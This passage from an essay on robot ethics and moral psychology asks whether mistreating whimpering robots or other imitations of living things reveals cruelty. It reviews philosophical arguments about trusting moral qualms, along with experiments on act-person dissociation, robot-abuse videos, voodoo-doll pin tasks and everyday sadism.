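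There are also reasons to doubt that A measures the same feeling as the replica gun did. The task records choices rather than discomfort, and A's correlation with the action questions in Miller's questionnaire was only 0.16, lower than O's. The researchers also had to drop everyone who always refused in the matching versions, because the formula sets A to 1 for them regardless of their other answers. That removed 54 students from the first experiment, who may well have been the most squeamish.

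### What a missing qualm says about a person

Suppose two people smack the baby doll against the table without hesitation when asked, but one winces whenever they see a child fall off a bicycle and the other feels nothing. Cen and colleagues' evidence gives more reason to worry about the second person, a difference that the two people's behavior with the doll would not have revealed.

Their correlations of −0.16 and −0.22 mean that differences in action aversion accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the differences in self-reported physical aggression. An observer who knows only that someone felt no qualm about the doll should therefore expect him to be only slightly more aggressive than average. The observer usually can't even be sure that he felt no qualm, because a person can feel a strong one and hide it, as many of Cushman's participants must have done when they carried on and pulled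 the trigger.

These experiments measured discomfort, but Sparrow's argument is about pleasure, and a person can lack discomfort without feeling pleasure. A participant who calmly fires a replica gun because a researcher asked him to may just be bored. Someone who beats a robot dog for fun may have no qualms, or he may have them and enjoy overriding them. His blood pressure and his answers to a questionnaire about stage knives would not distinguish him from an actor who is used to simulating violence.

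## Whether a misplaced qualm should be heeded

Suppose a woman has to hit a robot dog with a mallet to test its casing. The dog whimpers, and she feels reluctant to go on. She knows the whimper is a recording, so she believes her reluctance is a mistake. Whether she should ignore it depends partly on how far people should trust feelings they can't justify.

### Huckleberry Finn and Heinrich Himmler

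People sometimes do better by following a feeling they think is mistaken. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, takes an example from Mark Twain's novel. Huck, a boy from slave-owning Missouri, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has never questioned slavery, so he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, and he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. As Huck leaves, Jim calls him the best friend he ever had, and Huck feels sick. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck can't bring himself to betray Jim and says the man is white.

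Bennett points out that all of Huck's reasons favour turning Jim in. The only thing against it is sympathy, meaning any fellow-feeling, including a reluctance to hurt someone. Huck thinks he has been weak and decides to stop bothering about right and wrong, but he never concludes that slavery is wrong.

Bennett's example of the opposite outcome is Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps. In a speech, Himmler praised his generals for having seen hundreds of corpses and remained "decent fellows". Bennett takes him to mean that they should keep their human sympathies and carry out the murders anyway. Himmler also suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions, which his doctor attributed to inner conflict. He had reason to flatter himself and his generals, so the speech is weak evidence of what he felt. But if Bennett is right, a man can feel sympathy for his victims and still organise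 a genocide because he believes it is right.

Bennett's last example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who held that sinners deserve eternal torment and that the saved will rejoice to see it. Bennett suspects that Edwards had little sympathy to overcome, and considers his morality even worse than Himmler's.

Bennett concludes that people should test their principles against their sympathies, but he doesn't give sympathy "a blank cheque". If a sick child screams and clings to his mother when the doctor arrives, she may have to hand him over despite her pity.

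Like Huck, the woman with the mallet believes that her feeling is mistaken. Huck was wrong, and so were any followers of Descartes who suppressed their pity for dogs. She may be as sure as they were, so her confidence alone doesn't show that she is right.

A better reason to think she is right is that she knows where the whimper comes from. Huck's sympathy was a response to Jim's hopes and fears, which were real, and a living dog usually cries out because something hurts. The robot whimpers because an engineer put a recording in it. Bennett also describes how the poet Wilfred Owen stopped believing that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country after he saw soldiers die in the First World War and learned what such deaths were like. The woman, by contrast, learns nothing about the robot from a whimper she knew it would make.

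### The case against trusting the feeling

Some philosophers and psychologists think people trust their moral feelings too much. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), the philosopher Peter Singer discusses why most people in the trolley problem are more reluctant to save five people by pushing a stranger off a footbridge than by pulling a switch. Like Joshua Greene, he traces this to an evolved aversion to close-range violence, but he thinks it doesn't matter morally whether someone kills in a way that was possible a million years ago.

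Greene (2017), in *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, has come to put more weight on learning than on evolution, but thinks learned feelings can mislead people too. To be reliable, a feeling has to come from experience of similar cases, with feedback that fits what the person values. Greene describes an experiment in which a rat learns to press a lever for food. The researchers then let the rat eat until it is full and put it back with the lever. Under some conditions, it keeps pressing the lever even though it no longer wants the food.

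Greene imagines how three philosophical rats might respond. One says it has a duty to press the lever. Another says any rat who can sit unmoved in front of such a lever must lack virtue. The third notices that pressing does nobody any good and stops, despite feeling a bit uncomfortable.

The robot dog is much like the lever after the meal. People learn to recoil from kicking things that look like dogs because kicking real dogs hurts them, but kicking a robot doesn't hurt it. Greene has also argued that people should rely less on emotion when they face unfamiliar problems. *Neurons and normativity* (Dale, 2020) criticises his notion of unfamiliarity, but the argument about the robot doesn't depend on that notion, because the woman knows what is causing her reluctance and why it is misleading.

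Even so, the rat who talks about virtue is partly right. A rat that had the same training but felt no urge to press the lever might be a poor learner. Similarly, someone who feels nothing when a robot dog yelps may never have learned to mind when real dogs yelp, and that would be a fact about the person even if hitting the robot is harmless. Greene's argument implies that the woman's reluctance is no reason to spare the robot, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to hit it.

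Singer makes a similar concession about the footbridge case. He thinks pushing the stranger is the rational choice, but that we may not want to praise people who are capable of it, because they might push someone another time when doing so doesn't save more lives than it takes. This worry is weaker for a person who can hit a whimpering robot, since hitting a machine is much less like killing somebody.

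In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom objects to relying on empathy, by which he means feeling what another person seems to feel. He compares it to a spotlight that picks out one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. He discusses an experiment by Daniel Batson in which people read about a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness on a waiting list for treatment. Those asked to imagine her feelings were more likely to move her ahead of children with a stronger claim. A robot's whimper may distort people's priorities even more, because it draws sympathy to something with no needs. But Bloom also found the cruel guests in *Westworld* repugnant, so a person can distrust empathy and still think badly of people who torture robots.

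### The case for trusting it

*The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998) defends moral feelings in an argument against human cloning. Kass grants that revulsion isn't an argument, but thinks that in crucial cases it expresses a wisdom that people can't fully put into words. He doubts that anyone can give an adequate argument for the horror of incest or of mutilating a corpse, but he doesn't think that makes the horror suspect. He considers people who have lost the capacity to shudder shallow, and says that anyone who wants to dismiss a widespread repugnance must show that it is only timidity or superstition.

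Kass doesn't give a reliable way to tell the crucial cases from the others. Many white Americans once felt a revulsion at interracial marriage that expressed no wisdom. Even if Kass is right about who bears the burden of proof, the woman with the mallet can meet it by opening the casing and pointing to the loudspeaker.

His view is more plausible as a defence of the onlooker. Someone who shudders at the man with the bat may know that the robot feels nothing, and shudder because he seems to enjoy its cries so much. Telling her that the cries come from a loudspeaker does not answer that concern, although she may still be wrong about what he enjoys.

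The philosopher Peter Railton offers a more careful defence. *The affective dog and its rational tale* (Railton, 2014) argues that emotion is a flexible learning system rather than a set of fixed reactions. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) adds an idea from Hume, that sympathy lets people simulate what it is like to be someone else. They can then learn to notice harm and benefit without anyone teaching them rules.

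Railton discusses a well-known story about an adult brother and sister, Mark and Julie, who sleep together once, use contraception and come to no harm. Most people condemn them but struggle to say why. Railton argues that they were playing Russian roulette with their relationship, so people who condemn them may be responding to a real risk.

The woman's reluctance might also come from something she hasn't put into words. Perhaps a colleague is fond of the robot, or she has started to enjoy the test more than she would like, so it is worth taking a moment to check. If she finds nothing except the whimper, Railton's defence no longer gives her a reason to stop. He accepts that such feelings are only as informative as the experience behind them, and until recently almost everything that seemed to cry out in pain was a person or an animal.

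*Moral Learning, Rationality, and the Unreliability of Affect* makes a related objection to Railton, arguing that philosophers still have to give reasons for trusting their intuitions, even if they come from sophisticated learning. Eckl (2025), in *Taking Our Feelings Towards Animals Seriously*, likewise argues that if people can't think about morality without feelings, they should examine their feelings more closely.

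Chatbots are a harder case because nobody can inspect one and confirm that it feels nothing. But a chatbot can beg for mercy whether or not it feels anything, so the qualm a user has when it begs adds little to the reasons he already has for not tormenting it.

### Three people who hit the robot

Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl each hit the whimpering robot dog. Anna feels no qualm. Ben feels one but carries on because his company needs to know whether the casing is safe. Carl feels one too, and he enjoys overriding it.

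The experiments on pretend harm suggest that Anna's lack of feeling is only weak evidence about her character. If she is also indifferent when a real dog gets hurt, she is more like Jonathan Edwards as Bennett describes him.

Ben is like a surgeon who hates cutting into people but does it because the patient needs the operation. People don't think worse of the surgeon for overriding the feeling, and a surgeon who always gave in to it couldn't operate. But the ability to override a qualm is only as good as the reason for using it. Himmler prided himself on the same ability. Ben's reason is good if the test is useful and he stops when it is over. He would probably be glad to do the same test with the sound off if he could.

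Carl would leave the sound on. This looks worse, but there is an innocent explanation. People enjoy roller coasters partly because their bodies react as if in danger while they know they are safe. The psychologist Paul Rozin calls this pleasure "benign masochism". Carl may enjoy his own discomfort in the same way, as a false alarm. If so, his fun depends on knowing that the robot feels nothing, and he would be horrified to learn that it was a living dog.

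Carl may instead enjoy getting past the qualm because hitting the robot then feels like hurting a dog. He would then be closer to the person Sparrow calls cruel, and he might regret that the dog isn't real. He might also be trying to get rid of the qualm altogether, and it is hard to think of a good reason why a man with no need to hurt animals would want that.

Carl's behaviour is therefore more worrying than Anna's or Ben's, though it is still ambiguous. His qualm doesn't count much in his favour. It shows that he is not indifferent to signs of pain, but a sadist isn't indifferent to them either.

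Other people hit the robot once out of curiosity, feel a little bad and stop. They have no strong reason to override the qualm and take no pleasure in doing so. If they are right that the robot cannot suffer, it is hard to see what they did wrong.

### The cost of heeding every qualm

If the woman with the mallet had no reason to hit the robot, she would lose almost nothing by giving in to her reluctance. She could decline because she found the act unpleasant, without believing that the robot had feelings, as someone might decline to cut up a photograph of a friend.

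Heeding a misplaced qualm does more harm when the harsh treatment serves a purpose. In 2007 Joel Garreau described in *The Washington Post* how the American military tested a robot that cleared landmines by stepping on them. It lost a leg with each explosion and kept crawling on those it had left. The colonel in charge stopped the test because he found it inhumane. His reaction is easy to sympathise with, but the robot was meant to keep soldiers from losing their legs. If other officers stopped similar tests and this delayed the use of such robots, people could be maimed.

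Misplaced sympathy can also divert money and attention. In *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025) imagine a parent who is drawn to spend money on luxury features for a chatbot companion when the children need emergency dental care. They object to attachment only when it leads someone to neglect a being that has real needs, since people are fond of stuffed animals and weep at films without harm.

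It makes sense to treat a qualm about an act that resembles cruelty as a reason to pause and check whether anything will suffer. If the person has a good reason to go on and no good reason to think that anything will suffer, it is sensible to ignore the qualm. But regularly suppressing such feelings might dull them, so even someone who is right that a robot can't suffer may have a reason not to suppress them needlessly.

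### Designing machines that prompt fitting feelings

People wouldn't have to suppress misplaced qualms about machines if machines didn't cause such qualms. Schwitzgebel and Sebo propose that designers make AI systems that prompt emotional reactions appropriate to the systems' capacities and moral status. Schwitzgebel first suggested the idea with Mara Garza in 2015.

Designers can influence these reactions a good deal. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Ladak and colleagues in which 1,163 people compared AI systems with different features. People were more inclined to give a system moral consideration if it had a body, expressed emotion, made decisions autonomously or behaved helpfully towards others.

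A robot dog that whimpers but feels nothing is a case of what Schwitzgebel and Sebo call overshooting, because it prompts more sympathy than its moral status warrants. A label would not be enough to fix this. They imagine a machine that has an expressive face and voice but carries a label reading "I am not sentient". A user might believe the label and still feel that the machine is sentient, which is the position of the woman with the mallet. It would be better to build the dog without the whimper.

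The opposite mistake, undershooting, is to feel no qualm about an act that warrants one, and it could be much worse. Schwitzgebel and Sebo imagine an AI system with all the interests and feelings of a human adult, inside a bland box that can communicate only through text. It desperately wants to live, but it can display only a message that deleting the program will cancel its tasks, with a choice of yes or no. Few people would kill a pleading child for a $10,000 raise, but many might press "yes" for the same raise, even if told that the box contained a person.

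Schwitzgebel and Sebo make an exception for fiction and role-play, as long as people's ordinary attitudes return when the game is over. A horror game can therefore have characters who scream convincingly. It is less clear whether a robot dog sold for people to beat would count as role-play. The buyer may treat the beating as a game, but a guest who walks in may not know it is one.

The proposal also requires designers to know what moral status their systems have. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) objects that they may not be able to assess this with reasonable confidence. Schwitzgebel also proposes that developers should, as far as possible, not create systems whose moral standing is radically unclear, which would partly avoid the problem.

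Schwitzgebel and Sebo recommend that systems whose moral status is already unclear be designed to convey that uncertainty. A chatbot could explain why experts disagree about it, and designers could give more expressive faces and voices to the systems that are more likely to matter morally. This would be hard to do well, and companies that sell artificial companions have a financial reason to make them as lovable as possible. But if designers did follow the policy, a robot's cries would be better evidence that something was wrong, and a person who ignored them would have less of an excuse.

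## Experiments on how observers judge harmless cruelty

Anyone watching a person hit a whimpering robot has to guess what that person feels. Psychologists have studied these guesses by describing two people who do different objectionable things, then asking which act was worse and who is the worse person. People sometimes judge that the less wrong act shows the worse character, a pattern psychologists call an act-person dissociation.

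### The man who beat his girlfriend's cat

The best-known example comes from Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier (2011), *Moral signals, public outrage, and immaterial harms*. They asked 68 students to compare two men, each of whom learns that his girlfriend of eight years has been sleeping with someone else and flies into a rage. One beats up his girlfriend, and the other beats up his girlfriend's cat. The students answered on scales from 1 to 7, where 4 meant no difference between the men and higher numbers meant a harsher judgment of the cat-beater. Their answers averaged 3.04 for the acts and 4.47 for the men's characters. On average, then, they judged beating the woman to be the worse act but the man who beat the cat to be the worse person.

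Seeing the two men side by side might have affected people's answers, so in a second experiment 273 adults each read about only one of them. Each participant rated either the man's act or his character from 0 to 100, with higher numbers being worse.

| | Beat his girlfriend | Beat her cat |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 80 | 73 |
| Character | 51 | 61 |

The pattern was the same, though the differences were modest (about a third of a standard deviation for the act and half of one for character). The character questions also covered only how sadistic and cruel the man was and how likely he was to have normal human feelings. Someone could give the cat-beater the worse score and still think the other man was more dangerous to live with.

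The results count against rarity as the explanation for the gap between the two judgments, but don't rule it out. Rarity could matter because unusual behaviour is often more informative about a person, and the students did think that beating a cat was much less common. But those who thought it especially rare were no more inclined to think badly of the cat-beater (a correlation of −0.05), and the gap remained when the researchers controlled for rarity. Still, the sample was small, and if nearly all the students agreed that cat-beating was rarer, their answers varied too little to reveal much of a connection.

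Tannenbaum and colleagues leave open why people find the attack on the cat so revealing. Perhaps it is because the girlfriend had betrayed the man, which partly explains his violence without excusing it, whereas the cat had done nothing to him, just as a robot dog has done nothing to its owner.

The cat suffers, so the act is not harmless. The two men are also fictional, so the participants' judgments of them can't be right or wrong. Uhlmann and colleagues defend such judgments because people who are cruel to animals tend to be antisocial in other ways, but that evidence is about people who hurt real animals.

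In *Corrigendum*, Giner-Sorolla and Chapman (2017) revised some of the figures from their own repetition of the comparison, which had 87 American adult participants. Participants again rated beating the cat as less wrong (3.43, where 4 is neutral) and the cat-beater as the worse person (4.31), but both effects were small (0.30 and 0.25 standard deviations). When participants matched their feelings to photographs of faces, they leaned towards disgust at the cat-beater and anger at the woman-beater. The correction reduced the size of that contrast from 0.42 to 0.34.

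In another of their experiments, 158 people each read about someone who either wanted to hurt another person but did no harm, or did harm without wanting to. On a scale from 1 to 7, where lower scores meant worse character, those who only wanted to do harm averaged 1.91 and those who only caused it averaged 4.22. This difference is much bigger than the one between the cat-beater and the woman-beater. But the characters who wanted to do harm had a target who could have suffered it, so they are more like someone who attempts murder and fails than like a man who knows that his robot feels nothing.

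### Acts that harm nobody

Some experiments use acts with no victim. In *Acts, Persons, and Intuitions*, Uhlmann and Zhu asked 91 adults to compare a man who steals a dead chicken from a supermarket with a man who buys one, has sex with it, then cooks and eats it. Participants who judged the acts thought the theft was more immoral, but those who judged the men thought the one who had sex with the chicken had the worse character.

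Uhlmann and Zhu suggest that this is because a thief has an ordinary motive, such as needing money. Observers struggle to think of an ordinary motive for having sex with a chicken, so they look to the man's character for an explanation. They may reason the same way about someone who buys a whimpering robot dog and smashes it, since he pays for the robot and gains nothing obvious by destroying it.

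The pattern was less consistent in their other experiments. In one, 98 people read about either a man who ate a dog that a truck had killed or a man who kept a package of dried beef that had fallen off a delivery truck. They rated the dog-eater as the worse person (4.70 against 3.55 out of 7), but their ratings of the two acts did not differ significantly. The next experiment compared the dog-eater with a man who stole a steak from an unlocked truck. The 74 participants judged the dog-eater more harshly than his act (5.00 against 3.61), but they gave the thief a worse character score of 5.63. In a full act-person dissociation, the man who did the less wrong thing would also have been judged the worse person, which didn't happen here.

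A final experiment may help explain why people recoil from the man with the bat but struggle to say what he did wrong. Uhlmann and Zhu asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that they couldn't explain their own judgment. When judging the acts, people found their view of sex with the chicken harder to explain than their view of the theft (3.44 against 1.93), but when judging the men, they found their view of the thief harder to explain (3.52 against 2.48). So someone who can't say why it is wrong to beat a robot might find it easier to say what bothers her about the man who does it.

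These acts are disgusting rather than cruel, however, and disgust alone might lower people's opinion of someone. *When Actions Speak Volumes*, by Uhlmann, Zhu and Diermeier, uses an example that involves hostility instead. In one version, a factory manager who is unhappy with a coworker punches the coworker in the face. In the other, he mutters a racial slur to himself. The 82 participants judged the punch clearly more immoral, but thought the manager who muttered the slur had somewhat worse character.

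The slur is more like Sparrow's two butlers case than the robot dog case. It expresses contempt for real people, and the manager works with one of them, so observers have a fairly direct reason to worry about how he will treat that person.

### Hoping for a disaster

People can also think badly of someone for what he hopes will happen. Inbar, Pizarro and Cushman (2012), in *Benefiting From Misfortune*, told 97 people about Mr Green, a fund manager who buys "catastrophe bonds". In one version, the bonds pay out only if a severe earthquake hits a certain poor country, and it does. In the other, they pay out only if there is no earthquake, and there isn't. Green makes money in both versions and has no influence on earthquakes. People blamed him more when he profited from the disaster (4.33 against 2.35 on a scale from 1 to 9) and thought less of his character.

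Inbar and colleagues call their explanation the "wicked desires" account. By buying the first kind of bond, Green gives himself a reason to hope for an earthquake. The researchers tested this account with 116 people and a story about hurricanes. When Green stood to gain from a hurricane, people strongly agreed that he wanted one (7.35 out of 9) and gave him a blame score of 4.78. When the bonds would only make up for his firm's losses from one, these scores fell to 2.72 and 2.26.

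To check whether people simply disliked Green and disapproved of whatever he did, the researchers wrote a version in which he sells the bonds the next day because his firm needs cash. People who had read that he bet on an earthquake blamed him more for buying the bonds (4.58) than for selling them (3.35). Their disapproval was mild, since both scores were below the middle of the scale.

People thought worse of both the purchase and the man, so this is not an act-person dissociation. Inbar and colleagues expect similar judgments of someone who sticks pins in a voodoo doll of a rival without believing that it works, or who mutilates pictures of a former partner, but they did not test these cases. The prediction is plausible for the doll, because its owner may want his rival to suffer. It is less clear that it holds for the robot dog, whose owner need not want any real dog to be hurt.

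Observers also consider whether a person seems to enjoy the act. Uhlmann and colleagues describe an unpublished study by Gromet, Goodwin and Darley in which people read about a killing. Hints that the killer had enjoyed it made them think worse of him but didn't make them judge the killing more wrong. If people judge robot abuse in the same way, laughing while kicking a robot could damage a man's reputation more than kicking it again.

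### Whether observers imagine a victim

Kurt Gray, Liane Young and Adam Waytz proposed a rival explanation in 2012, arguing that people understand wrongdoing as one party hurting another. On this view, someone who condemns an apparently harmless act has a victim in mind, such as the coworker who might have overheard the slur. If so, participants in experiments on "harmless" acts are judging harm they imagine.

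In *Mindless, Harmless, and Blameworthy*, Pizarro, Tannenbaum and Uhlmann (2012) reply that people judge some clearly harmless acts to be wrong. But readers of a story may imagine that somebody was hurt even when they are told that nobody was.

Inbar and colleagues have better evidence, because they asked people whether Green had somehow affected the country's fate. The answers did not depend on which bonds he had bought, so a belief that he magically caused hurricanes can't explain why people blamed him more for buying one kind. In another of their experiments, 200 people read about an investor who bet that a company's shares would either rise or fall. People blamed him more if he had bet on a fall. Whether the shares then fell or rose made no significant difference.

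Imagined victims also don't easily explain act-person dissociations. If people pictured someone suffering because of what the man did with the chicken, they should have thought worse of the act, yet they rated it less wrong than a theft. If they instead pictured someone he would hurt later, they had already decided that he was the sort of person who hurts people, so this explanation is hard to tell apart from a judgment of character.

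The explanation is more promising for robots, because a robot that flinches already looks like a victim. Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel (2020) note in *I saw it on YouTube!* that people may be more inclined to see a robot as human when someone abuses it. Keijsers, Bartneck and Eyssel point out that people's views on acceptable ways to treat a robot depend partly on how much of a mind they see in it. An observer who says that a robot feels nothing might therefore still be reacting to its apparent pain.

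### How character affects blame

Observers infer a person's character from what he did, but their view of his character can also change their view of the act. In a second experiment, the researchers who studied the muttered slur asked 249 people to compare stealing a car with defacing a picture of Martin Luther King Jr. Among those who judged the acts first, 37% said that defacing the picture was more immoral, though 59% then said that it showed worse character. Among those who judged character first, 51% said that defacing the picture was more immoral. Similarly, someone who says that it is wrong to beat a robot may think so because they already dislike the person who does it.

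Psychologists disagree about how character affects blame. Some think people mainly blame others for having a bad character. Others think character matters only as evidence of what someone intended. For example, if a dishonest woman leaves a shop without paying for her ice cream, we are more likely to suspect that she did it on purpose.

In *Blame for Hum(e)an beings*, Murray, O'Neill and colleagues combine these views in a "two-channel" model. Character affects blame indirectly, as evidence of intentions, and directly, because people blame someone more when a misdeed reflects a relevant flaw than when it is out of character.

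To test for the direct effect, the researchers first told 151 people exactly what a man named Jim had intended when he wronged his roommate, for instance by taking the roommate's ice cream. After deciding how much to blame him, people learned whether he was generally honest or dishonest and could revise their judgment by up to three points either way. Blame rose by 1.76 points on average if Jim was dishonest and fell by 0.52 if he was honest. People already knew Jim's intentions, so learning about his character should not have changed their judgment if character mattered only as evidence of intentions. However, some people may have changed their answers because the researchers seemed to expect it.

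In a second study, with 159 people, participants revised their judgments when they learned something relevant about the wrongdoer, such as whether he was selfish, but not when they learned whether he was clean. In a third study, the direct effect depended on whether people thought the misdeed reflected who Jim was deep down.

If this model applies to robots, observers should judge the man with the bat more harshly when they know he is rough with animals, and more leniently when they know he is normally gentle. Knowing that he never washes up should make no difference. But Jim wronged somebody, so these experiments don't show whether people would blame a cruel man for an act they consider harmless.

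### Watching people abuse robots

Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, compared the abuse of a robot with the abuse of a person. They used a realistic video, released by the film studio Corridor Digital in 2019, in which men kick, taunt and finally shoot at a humanoid robot. The studio had filmed an actor and then covered him with a computer-generated robot, so the same abuse existed in two versions. Bartneck and Keijsers cut each version into clips and showed people either the man or the robot as the victim.

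Viewers rated 14 clips of abuse on a scale from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (required). Among the 127 people analyzed, ratings averaged 2.40 for abuse of the man and 2.53 for abuse of the robot, which was not a significant difference. In two further clips the victim fought back, and viewers found this more acceptable from the man (3.74) than from the robot (2.99).

The results don't show that people think kicking a robot is as bad as kicking a man, because failing to find a difference doesn't prove there is none. When the researchers put back the 39 people they had excluded, most of them for finding the footage unrealistic, viewers were slightly more accepting of abuse of the robot than of the man, though still not significantly so. A score of 2.40 lies between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon", which is lenient for clips that include shooting at a man. Some viewers may have suspected that he was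 an actor. The researchers also didn't tell viewers whether the robot could feel pain, so some may have thought it was a real victim.

Bartneck and Keijsers asked about the behaviour, not the men's characters. The "bullies" were taking part in a film, so if the question had been about character, we could have partly checked the answers, which is rarely possible. A viewer who took the footage as real and concluded that the men were cruel would have had no good evidence for it.

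Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, showed 201 people a video of someone abusing a spider-like, two-legged or humanoid robot. Viewers rated how human the robot seemed and how angry and guilty they felt.

| Robot | Humanness | Anger | Guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spider-like | 2.01 | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Two-legged | 2.52 | 4.19 | 3.46 |
| Humanoid | 2.76 | 4.12 | 3.15 |

Viewers were significantly angrier about how people treated the two-legged and humanoid robots than about the treatment of the spider-like one. They found the two-legged robot the eeriest, but this didn't make them less angry.

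The viewers' reasons, like their anger, varied with the robot they saw. Those who saw the spider-like robot mostly discussed whether it could feel anything and whose property it was. One compared breaking it to smashing a phone in anger, and some who objected called it wasteful. Viewers of the other two robots talked more about the people in the video. One called the treatment "a bad reflection on the people kicking it around", and another asked, "If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?" Yang and colleagues describe these reasons without counting them, so it is hard to tell how much they differed between robots. The 2025 paper also sometimes calls the humanoid robot four-legged and animal-like, which makes its account of those viewers harder to interpret.

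In their 2026 paper, which appears to use the same 201 people, Yang and colleagues split viewers into two halves by how much weight they put on care and fairness relative to loyalty, authority and purity. Viewers in both halves criticised the character of the people who abused the two-legged and humanoid robots, though those who put more weight on care and fairness tended to do so more strongly.

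Yang and colleagues attribute the differences between the robots mainly to how human they looked, but the kind of abuse differed too. Several viewers thought the spider-like robot's legs were being removed to test whether it could still walk, whereas the people in the other two videos laugh at the robot. The laughter suggests that these people were enjoying themselves, which may be why viewers turned to the question of character. To test this, researchers would need to show the same robot being kicked in the same way by someone who laughs and by someone who takes notes.

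## Personality studies of people who do it

Observers often suspect that someone who enjoys tormenting a robot is cruel, aggressive or lacking in empathy. Psychologists can partly test this suspicion by comparing how people treat a robot or other imitation of a living thing with their scores on personality questionnaires and their behaviour towards others.

### Pins in a doll

The voodoo doll task is the closest thing to a standard test. Participants imagine that a doll is a particular person and choose how many pins to stick in it, usually from 0 to 51. Dewall, Finkel and colleagues introduced it in *The Voodoo Doll Task* (2013), which reported nine studies of 1,376 people in total. They reasoned that people transfer a person's characteristics to a doll that represents that person, so stabbing the doll has something in common psychologically with hurting the person. They concluded that the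 number of pins is a valid measure of both lasting and passing aggressive inclinations.

Temporary states matter a great deal in the best-known study to use the doll. Brad Bushman and colleagues gave a doll and 51 pins to each partner in 107 heterosexual couples, married for an average of 12 years (Healio, 2014). Every evening for 21 days, participants stuck pins in the doll according to how angry they were with their spouse. They also measured their blood sugar. Later they played a 25-round game, supposedly against their spouse, in which the winner blasted the loser with loud noise through headphones. People with lower blood sugar stuck more pins in the doll and chose louder and longer blasts.

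Bushman's team thought that people need sugar to control themselves. Lange and Kurzban (2014) reject that explanation in *Sugar levels relate to aggression in couples without supporting the glucose model*. Whoever is right about sugar, the evidence claim depends on whether the people who stabbed the doll were the ones who blasted their spouses. Both acts were associated with low blood sugar, which suggests some connection, but a direct correlation between pins and blasts would be better evidence. The pins also measured anger at one person, so they are weak evidence of how someone treats anybody else.

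McCarthy and Elson (2018), in *A Conceptual Review of Lab-Based Aggression Paradigms*, argue that the voodoo doll task doesn't measure aggression. They define aggression as behaviour intended to harm someone who wants to avoid it, and most participants don't believe that the pins will hurt anyone. They consider it unclear how much researchers can infer about aggressive behaviour from the task.

This is a fair criticism of the task as a measure of aggression, but it also makes the task relevant to robots. Like the man with the robot dog, someone who sticks pins in a doll knows the act is harmless. If the number of pins predicted how people treat others, that would support the evidence claim.

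Randy McCarthy had earlier helped test a version of the task in which parents imagined the doll was their child. Discover's *Would You Stick Pins In A Voodoo Doll of Your Child?* reports that about 80% of the parents used no pins. The researchers, who saw 196 of the parents in person, conceded that the task was artificial but concluded it was a valid proxy for aggressive parenting. They reached this conclusion by checking whether parents who used more pins also had known risk factors for hurting a child, which is weaker evidence than observing the parents at home.

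Most people also use few pins on a stranger. In *Opposite associations of collective narcissism and in-group satisfaction with intergroup aggression*, 274 Polish students could stick up to 51 pins in an outline of a Syrian refugee, and they used 1.46 on average. The standard deviation was 5.81, about four times the average, so a small number of students must have used many pins. The results of such studies can therefore depend heavily on a few people.

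*The role of worldviews, radicalization risk factors, and personality in harassment* (Gligorić, Reinhardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a study that used a doll that looked like an elderly scientist in a lab coat. Participants were told that they could "release this negative energy" by clicking on the doll to insert pins. Someone who did so may only have been doing what the researchers seemed to want. The researchers excluded 20 people who used an extreme number of pins, leaving 413 for analysis, though those 20 might have been the most interesting. In a second study, people with more psychopathic and narcissistic traits approved more of harassing scientists. But that study had no doll, so it can't show whether people with these traits would have used more pins.

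### Killing bugs in a coffee grinder

In *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tested whether people who say they enjoy cruelty choose it when given the chance. They use "everyday sadism" to mean enjoyment of cruelty in people who otherwise seem normal.

Researchers told psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs, and offered them a choice of four: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets or enduring pain from ice water. Students who chose to kill bugs got a modified coffee grinder and three cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, each holding a live pill bug (a kind of woodlouse). They were told to drop the bugs into the machine, force down the cover and grind them up. The machine made a crunching sound, but a hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades.

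Of the 71 students with usable data, 27% chose to kill bugs, 27% to help kill them, 34% to clean toilets and 13% to put up with the ice water. Students who agreed more with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting" were more likely to choose killing. Each standard deviation increase in sadism score multiplied the odds of choosing it by 2.10, after the researchers controlled for gender, fear of bugs, and three other unpleasant traits, including psychopathy. An increase of that size would raise a 27% chance of choosing to kill to about 43%.

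The odds ratio for one point on the sadism scale was 3.41, which is a fairly large effect, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 1.09 to 10.76, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Among students with high sadism scores, those who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than those who chose something else. Among students with low scores, the difference was not significant.

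A second experiment, with another 71 students, had a human target. After winning a round of a game, participants could blast their opponent with noise, although the opponent never chose to blast them. To do so, some first had to count letters in nonsense text, a deliberately boring job. Only those high in sadism were willing to do this to hurt someone. Scores on the sadism questionnaire also correlated at −0.56 with empathic concern, so people who said they enjoyed hurting others tended to feel much less sympathy for people in trouble.

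The coffee grinder study is weak evidence about harmless cruelty. No bug died, but the students thought the bugs were dying, so their choice showed a willingness to kill something alive. They were like the man who stabs a dummy that he takes for his sleeping rival. The study would be a closer comparison with the man with the bat if the students had known about the barrier or the bugs had been obvious robots.

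### Whether sadists need a victim

If sadists enjoy only real suffering, they may have little interest in mistreating robots. *Sadism and Aggressive Behavior* (Chester, DeWall and Enjaian, 2019) reports eight studies with 2,255 participants in total. People who scored higher on sadism were more aggressive towards others, including people who had done nothing to them. They also enjoyed the aggression more, but this depended on whether they thought the other person had suffered.

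In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Chester describes how the researchers tested this. After participants had blasted someone with noise, the researchers told half of them that it had given the victim a painful migraine, and the other half that it had been only a little annoying. Sadists got more pleasure than other people only when they believed the noise had caused a migraine. When they heard that it had done no real harm, they got less pleasure than other people.

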